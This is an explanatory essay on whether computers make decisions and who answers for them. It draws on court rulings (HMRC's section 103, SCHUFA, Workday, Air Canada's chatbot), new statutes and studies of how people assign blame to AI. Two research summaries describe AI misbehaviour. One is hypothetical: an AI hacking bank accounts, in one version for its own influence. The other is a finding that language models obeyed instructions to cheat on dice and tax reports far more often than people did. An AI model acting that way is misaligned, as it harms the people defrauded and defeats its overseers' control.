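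The main ruling on section 103 is the Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Marano had not filed his return for 2012–13, and HMRC charged him a £100 penalty. In 2017 it assessed him for £5.7 million of tax, and it then added penalties of £574,422. Marano demanded proof that an officer had been involved in both the original notice to file and the penalties.

The first tribunal had no direct evidence of an officer's involvement. It reasoned that HMRC's staff must have authorised the programs, because otherwise somebody had hacked the computer or it was writing its own programs. This is close to the argument that the programmer has already decided. The Upper Tribunal called the first tribunal's reasoning speculation. HMRC had produced records showing that the notices had gone out, but nothing to show who had set the criteria or even whose computers had sent the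 notices. An earlier case had revealed that HMRC outsourced some of this work.

Marano would have won without section 103. The Upper Tribunal held that the section had removed the need to prove an officer's involvement, and the Court of Appeal agreed on 26 July 2024. "HMRC" in the section means the department itself, so HMRC has to prove only that a notice came from the department.

Lady Justice Asplin, who gave the judgment, wrote that HMRC can obviously act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers. She noted that both sides accepted that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, and added that Parliament did not intend section 103 to authorise the use of artificial intelligence. *Section 103* (2020), an article by the law firm Travers Smith, had read the section as authorising it.

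Her remarks give only limited support to the view that only humans decide, because nobody in the case argued the opposite and the court said it was not considering whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement. The ruling also has the odd result that HMRC, which acts only through individuals, no longer has to show that any individual did anything about Marano's notice. The court could settle who had the authority without finding out who, if anyone, had made a decision.

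### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. These decisions still require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

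In the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether Article 22 applies when a lender buys its scores from another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman the court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

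This is the objection from use, made by a supplier. The court rejected it, holding that producing a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost every case.

The judges gave two main reasons. They read "decision" broadly, as covering acts that can affect a person in many ways, including the calculation of a score. They also saw a gap in the protection if SCHUFA were right. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have made an automated decision, and the lender could not have explained the score, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it. The second reason is a good one for making SCHUFA answer her questions, but a weaker one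 for thinking that SCHUFA, or its computer, decided on her loan in the ordinary sense.

The court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and decisions that usually match the scores don't prove strong reliance. Suppose two lenders each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores. One looks only at the score. The other reads every file before seeing the score, and reaches the same result because the applicants are bad risks. Telling the lenders apart requires asking what each would have done if the agency had sent better scores for the same applicants. The first would have granted the loans, and the second would still have refused most of them.

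The ruling also counts against the exclusivity premise, at least in law. The lender still decided whether to make a contract with OQ. If her score had the influence that the German court described, SCHUFA had also made a decision about her, though it used a computer to do so. The Court of Justice left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows most automated decisions more freely than the European rule does, but it requires that people can learn about them, comment on them, contest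 them and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

The word "meaningful" distinguishes this test from Douer and Meyer's measure, which gives the highest score to an employee who tosses a coin. Neither she nor an employee who signs whatever the model recommends is meaningfully involved, because neither evaluates anything.

The colleague who defers to the model because its record was better than hers is a harder case. The test is about involvement in taking the decision, which suggests that hers would not count for applicants whose files she never opened. If so, British law treats a person as having taken part only if they made something close to a decision in Moor's broad sense. It doesn't apply the same standard to the machine, since a crude scorecard and a sophisticated language model can both produce a solely automated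 decision.

### The employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in federal court in California, arguing that the software company should answer for decisions that employers delegated to it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that every one of them turned him down. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

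Workday was not going to employ Derek Mobley, so he had to explain why laws about employers applied to it. He argued, among other things, that those laws also cover an employer's agents. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this part of his claim to proceed. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim that it had discriminated intentionally.

At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. He alleged that employers had handed over to Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants. She wrote that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying the employers' criteria by rote. She thought that an artificial distinction between software and human decision makers could gut anti-discrimination laws.

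The agent in this theory is Workday, the company. Its software is not a legal agent, and Mobley can't sue it. An employer that hires a recruitment consultant to read applications delegates that task to the consultant. On Mobley's account, these employers likewise delegated the task, and any authority that went with it, to Workday, which used a program to do it.

Even so, the argument depends on what the software does. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an agent of every employer that lists its applicants in one, because the spreadsheet doesn't pick anyone. Mobley's theory works only if Workday's program does part of a recruiter's job by comparing applicants and rejecting some of them. So this test, unlike those in the tax cases, depends partly on something like ability. It requires only that the program take part in the process, which someone can do without making the decision,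 as a witness does in a trial. The program doesn't have to be conscious or understand what a job is.

In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. This step was preliminary, and neither order established that the software had discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

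### Decisions reserved to people

Some legislatures have reserved certain decisions for humans. In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. It already had a stricter rule for health insurance. Insurers often have to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and some use software to help. Since January 2025, the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the field, to refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary.

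The insurer may still use software in its reviews, but the professional must consider the patient's medical history, her individual circumstances and her own doctor's recommendation. Even a licensed human doctor would break this rule by signing a hundred refusals in an afternoon without opening the files. The legislature reserved both the deciding and the signing to clinicians. A ban on decisions made by AI alone is easier to get around unless it also sets out what the person has to do.

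Such laws don't show that only humans can be decision makers, just as a rule against judges hearing their relatives' cases doesn't show that judges are unable to decide those cases. A judge whose brother is on trial could hear the evidence, weigh it and reach a verdict, perhaps even the correct one. The rule takes away her authority because people have good reasons not to want her to use her ability in that case.

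A sceptic can reply that judges are obviously able to make decisions, whereas computers may not be, and that these laws, like the page from 1979, may only forbid people to treat a computer's output as a decision. The prohibition is useful either way, because an insurer can refuse treatment based on an output whether or not that output counts as a decision.

### One refusal under each test

The tests can give different results for the same case. Suppose the bank buys its lending model from a supplier, and an employee confirms a refusal without reading the application. Some of these rules apply only to governments or employers, but one can still ask how the reasoning behind each rule would apply to the bank.

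| Test | Who decided on the loan? | What it implies about the computer's ability | Where it puts the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental process (*Pintarich* majority) | Perhaps nobody, if the employee reached no conclusion about the applicant | A computer without a mind can't supply the missing conclusion | With the authorised person, even one who doesn't know she has it |
| Attribution by statute (section 495A) | The bank's chief executive, say, if a statute named her | A program can yield something that the law calls a decision | With the person named |
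| The department's own act (section 103) | The bank, if the refusal was its own | Nothing, since nobody has to prove how the refusal came about | With the organisation |
| Influence (SCHUFA) | The supplier as well as the bank, if the bank relies strongly on the output | An output can be enough to settle the matter, however the program reached it | With the companies, which must follow the rules on automated decisions |
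| Meaningful involvement (UK Act of 2025) | The bank, by a solely automated decision | A decision doesn't need a person's evaluation | With the bank, subject to safeguards for the applicant |
| Delegated function (*Mobley*) | The bank, with the supplier as its agent if it handed over the task of refusing people | The program can take part in choosing, if it does more than apply the bank's criteria by rote | Partly with the supplier |
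| Reservation to humans | Nobody who was entitled to, if the law required a person to consider the application | Nothing, since a ban doesn't show inability | With people only |

Only the first test gives any support to the claim that computers cannot decide, and only because it includes the word "mental". The judges who used it were considering a template that evaluated nothing, so they had no reason to ask whether a more capable program could do the work of a mind.

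The critics of computers have a stronger case on authority, because none of these rules gives a program authority in its own right. Section 495A comes closest. It allows a program to grant someone a visa without any official considering her application, but Parliament still treated every such decision as the minister's.

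## Whether calling computers decision makers hides human responsibility

Australian law treats a program's visa decisions as the minister's, so somebody has to answer for them. Everyday speech has no such rule, and people disagree about whether it does more harm to say that computers decide or to deny it. Moor thought that if we deny it, we will fail to notice how much control we have given computers. Other writers on computer ethics think that saying computers decide will lead us to blame them for what people did.

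### Control and blame

Moor described some of what computers do as making decisions because he thought the description was true, and because "to see it otherwise tends to minimize our appreciation" of how much computers could affect society. Handing over decisions means handing over control, and he thought the ultimate question was which parts of our lives, if any, computers should control. A bank that thinks of its lending model as office software may give little thought to buying it. If its directors told each other that the model would now decide who got a loan, they would be more likely to ask how well it decided.

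According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Ladd worried in 1989 about the opposite mistake, the illusion that "we have 'delegated' or 'abdicated' our decision-making powers to computers" and made them responsible for the results. A clerk who refused a loan could expect to face an angry customer. Once a program does her work, people may assume it has taken over her responsibility, when nobody has.

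In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that so many people build a system that no one can say whose fault an error was, that people excuse bugs as inevitable, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it.

People are tempted to blame the computer partly because of how they assign fault. On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, someone is at fault for a harm if he caused it, he acted carelessly or meant to do harm, and his conduct made that kind of harm likely. At a bank, a programmer may have been careless while an employee ran the program and sent the refusal, so neither of them clearly meets all three conditions. The computer can seem to meet them all, because it was closest to the harm and people readily credit it with intentions. Once people have blamed it, they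 may stop looking for anyone else at fault. Donald Gotterbarn, who writes on the ethics of software, similarly thought the phrase "computer error" discouraged programmers from seeing the errors as their own.

Even if both sides are right about the effects of calling computers decision makers, whether computers decide remains an open question. Instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded, which is good advice even though many guns are empty. Similarly, saying that computers decide might be wise or unwise whether or not they do. A follower of Searle can accept everything Moor says about control, because a machine that decides nothing can still determine who gets a loan. Someone who is sure that computers decide can share Ladd's worry, because a bank could just as conveniently blame a program that really had made the decision.

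The argument from blame also needs the premise that if the computer made the decision, people are not responsible for it. This is the exclusivity premise applied to responsibility instead of deciding. Ladd himself rejected this premise, writing that one person's being responsible "does not entail that other persons are not also responsible".

### Causing an outcome and answering for it

Moor held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not morally or legally responsible for them, and remarked that one cannot sue a computer. People therefore have to answer for these decisions, and Moor thought that this duty continues after they install the computer. He thought that whenever a computer makes decisions, people should ask what it is competent to do, how this has been shown, and why, given our goals and values, it is better to use the computer than a person. He expected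 economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

Moor also saw that people could misuse the word "decide". A company spokesman could announce that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff when it has only worked out which 20 percent of the employees have the least seniority. People at the company chose both the size of the layoff and seniority as the test. The announcement is misleading because it is false, and Moor could object to it as strongly as Ladd would. His remedy was to find out what the computer did, and he held that people should not accept "the computer says so" as a reason until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence.

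Calling the computer a mere tool can also hide responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the belief that technology is ethically neutral as another barrier to responsibility, and reports Ladd's suggestion that people believe this partly because they don't notice the computers they use. If they don't notice a system, they won't ask whether anyone should have chosen it. A bank manager who says the bank "just uses software" can avoid awkward questions as easily as one who says the software decided.

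He could avoid both mistakes by saying, "I chose to let this program decide on small loans, and I have to answer for that." He would then be admitting how much he has handed over, without pretending that his responsibility went with it. Somebody who denies that computers decide could say "settle" instead of "decide" and admit the same thing.

William Bechtel argued in 1985 that computers could be responsible for their decisions. He thought that people might not be responsible for the decisions themselves, but would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility". Similarly, if a flying instructor's former pupil lands badly, he is responsible for the landing, but she is still responsible for having passed him.

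Bechtel's and Moor's views are harder to combine than they seem. If people answer only for the preparation, and the computer can't answer for anything, then nobody answers for a bad decision by a well-prepared machine. Suppose the manager tested his program thoroughly, checks it every quarter, and can show that it treats applicants better than his clerks did, but it still wrongly refuses somebody. Perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a careful doctor misses a rare disease, but the bank can still owe the applicant an explanation and a second look. Nissenbaum recommended separating accountability from liability to pay compensation, and she favoured strict liability for defective consumer software and for software with a large effect on society. Under strict liability, the owner pays whether or not anybody was at fault, and so gains nothing by proving that the computer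 decided.

### Twenty-nine students

Researchers can investigate whether people who think computers make decisions actually blame them. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science undergraduates at a Californian university for an hour and a half each. All were men, because too few women were enrolled. Friedman and Peter Kahn had already argued that computers lack the intentionality that moral agency requires, and Friedman now wanted to know what people who understood computers thought.

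The students considered two errors. In one, a computer gives a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer that rates job seekers rejects a qualified worker. Each story had three versions. In one version, the computer worked entirely alone. In another, someone with little authority or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, operated it. In the third, someone with authority and expertise, such as the patient's physician, oversaw its use.

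Seventy-nine percent of the students said that computers can make decisions, and 45 percent said that computers can have intentions. On average, 21 percent consistently blamed the computer for the error, and this share did not differ significantly between the versions. In the group of 29, about 23 students thought computers make decisions and about six consistently blamed the computer, so at least 17 credited computers with decisions without consistently blaming them. Everyone who said that computers make decisions also said that they do it differently from people.

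Of the students' reasons for blaming the computer, 96 percent referred to its part in the chain of events that led to the harm. Of their reasons for blaming people, 80 percent referred to a failure to meet some reasonable standard, as in negligence. The students who blamed the computer may therefore have meant little more than what Moor called causal responsibility. Friedman and Millett were more worried, and concluded that designers should make it clear through the system itself that a person is responsible for the consequences of using it. That advice is sensible for a radiation machine regardless of what the students meant.

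We can't infer how a refused borrower would react today from a small group of men who studied programming in 1995, but later and larger research found something similar. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which a total of 1,153 participants judged AI systems that had made harmful decisions about people. Participants blamed both developers and users highly. They blamed developers more if the decision seemed unfair and users more if it seemed harmful, but neither made much difference to how much they blamed the machine. When the system gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as a person's race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more, but not the machine.

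Participants who thought it made sense to blame machines blamed the AI as much as the people involved, and the others didn't blame it. Lima and colleagues had planned to test whether perceived autonomy was the cause, but they failed to change how autonomous the system seemed. They found this pattern in participants' written explanations instead, so it shows only that these opinions occur together. It fits the 17 students, who seem to have had separate opinions about whether computers decide and whether one can blame them.

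### Describing the same AI as a tool or an agent

Ladd and Nissenbaum feared the effects of describing a computer in a certain way, so the best test is to change only the description. Epstein, Levine and colleagues studied this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), after Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000. They found that calling the AI an agent rather than a tool changed how human it seemed, and that people who saw it as more human assigned it a different share of the responsibility and gave the people involved different amounts of credit.

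In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested the effect on blame more directly. They gave 122 students at the University of South Carolina a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the other, the company designed Dr. A.I. to provide good advice, and the dangerous recommendation came out of it. The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

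| Average responsibility of | AI described as an agent | AI described as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages hardly differ. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide here because many students chose 0, 50 or 100, so they used a statistical model suited to such answers. According to that model, students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent, and experienced students did not. By the model's estimate, the agent version also reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, the effect Nissenbaum would fear most. But the company's average was slightly higher in that version. Both results can be right, because the model's estimate of the wording's effect depends on a student's experience with AI, but together they are weak evidence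 for a shift of blame. The versions also differ in more than grammar, since only one calls the recommendation an error.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts and more people. Their 815 participants, all living in the United States, read seven or eight pages of articles. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, in a version that either described the systems in human terms or avoided doing so. One passage in the human-like version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version mentions only the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility in short stories where the use of an AI led to some harm.

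Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on how much responsibility participants assigned to any of the three parties. For language models alone, the results for the user and the AI were inconclusive.

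The researchers also gave 97 people alarming articles about AI, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. The articles did change opinions about AI's effect on society and about safety testing. But the evidence favoured no change in how these readers ranked users and developers, so it is uncertain whether any text of this length could change opinions about responsibility. A single session also can't show how hearing "the computer decided" for twenty years would affect those opinions.

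The same experiment offers no more support for Moor's practical argument. Hou and colleagues asked participants whether people might lose control of AI, and the combined results again suggested that the wording had little or no effect. The questions were about things like whether people could still switch off very advanced systems, so the answers don't show whether a bank's directors would take more care over a program they called a decision maker. But anyone who rejects Ladd's worry because words seem to have little effect should be equally doubtful about Moor's argument.

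### Leaving the means to the machine

People's judgments changed much more when the stories changed what the AI did. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the user had told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user had told it only to make money. In a third, the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted money to gain influence. About 50 people read each version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

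| What the user chose | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Only the goal | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame falls by 37 points when the AI chooses the means. This isn't obviously an evasion of responsibility, since someone who asks for money has done less wrong than someone who asks for a robbery. If anything, it is surprising that the user is still blamed so much. But these stories mentioned no developer, so the AI was the only other candidate for blame. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer, participants judged the developer to be an important cause and the user a smaller one, while the AI's rating did not fall. When they swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants treated the person as more of a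 cause than an AI that had done the same thing.

Using an AI doesn't always reduce a person's blame. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in four countries in which participants judged people who produced harmful or beneficial text. British participants blamed people who had used a language model more than people who had worked without one.

The person who instructs a computer may have a stronger motive than these onlookers to think that the machine did it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) calls a computer that stands between people and the harm they do a "moral buffer". In one of its mostly military examples, the American army's Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq and killed three airmen. The operators had only ten seconds to veto what the computer proposed. An operator in that position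 might well feel that the machine was in charge. That view would be partly justified for the operator, but not for the people who set the ten-second limit. The paper also describes an experiment with simulated flights in which volunteers who had to justify their performance were less likely to make errors by following automated advice. Telling people that they must explain themselves may do more good than telling them which verb to use for what computers do, especially as people are not very good at judging their own share of a result.

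Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what people do when a machine can be dishonest for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for every point they reported. The true total was 35, so a liar could earn at most 25 cents extra. About 95 percent of the people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine do the reporting. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". About half were honest when they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of examples, and about 15 percent were when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

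Köbis and colleagues attribute this to vague instructions, which let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. That is plausible, but part of the drop may come from the way they counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had a 14 percent chance of being classed as honest. Participants' answers to questions about their moral feelings were also inconclusive.

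The machine behind the dial wasn't a decision maker even in Moor's broad sense, because it didn't evaluate anything. It raised or lowered the true numbers at random until they added up to the total that the setting called for. People who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could still distance themselves from the lie. So people can hide their responsibility behind a computer even if the computer makes no decisions and they have no theory that computers do.

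When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary English, they asked machines to cheat on the die rolls no more often than they asked other people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83 percent of the income on average, and people 85 percent. Human and machine agents differed far more in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat completely, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 60 percent of the time in the tax experiment and 95 percent with the dice. Companies have since replaced those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

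This makes Moor's question about control a practical one. A manager who tells a loan officer to turn away applicants from a poor district needs her cooperation, and she may refuse. If he gives the same instruction to a program that always complies, nobody else has a chance to object. That makes him more responsible for the result, so it would be odd for him to say afterwards that the computer decided.

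### The airline and its chatbot

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Air Canada made the best-known attempt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the week.

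The chatbot was wrong. According to another page of the same website, which the chatbot's answer linked to, the airline would not consider applications made after the journey. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it a remarkable submission. People often attribute the separate-entity claim to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's description of the airline's argument. He held that the chatbot is just part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site, whether it comes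 from a chatbot or a static page. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The chatbot probably hadn't decided anything, since it only gave wrong information about a policy that people had made. Rivers didn't need to ask whether it had, because Air Canada would have been liable either way. As the Civil Resolution Tribunal records it, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives told customers, whether they were people or a chatbot, but companies generally do have to answer for what their staff tell customers. If an employee at the ticket desk had given Moffatt the same advice, Air Canada would not have escaped liability by proving that the employee could make decisions.
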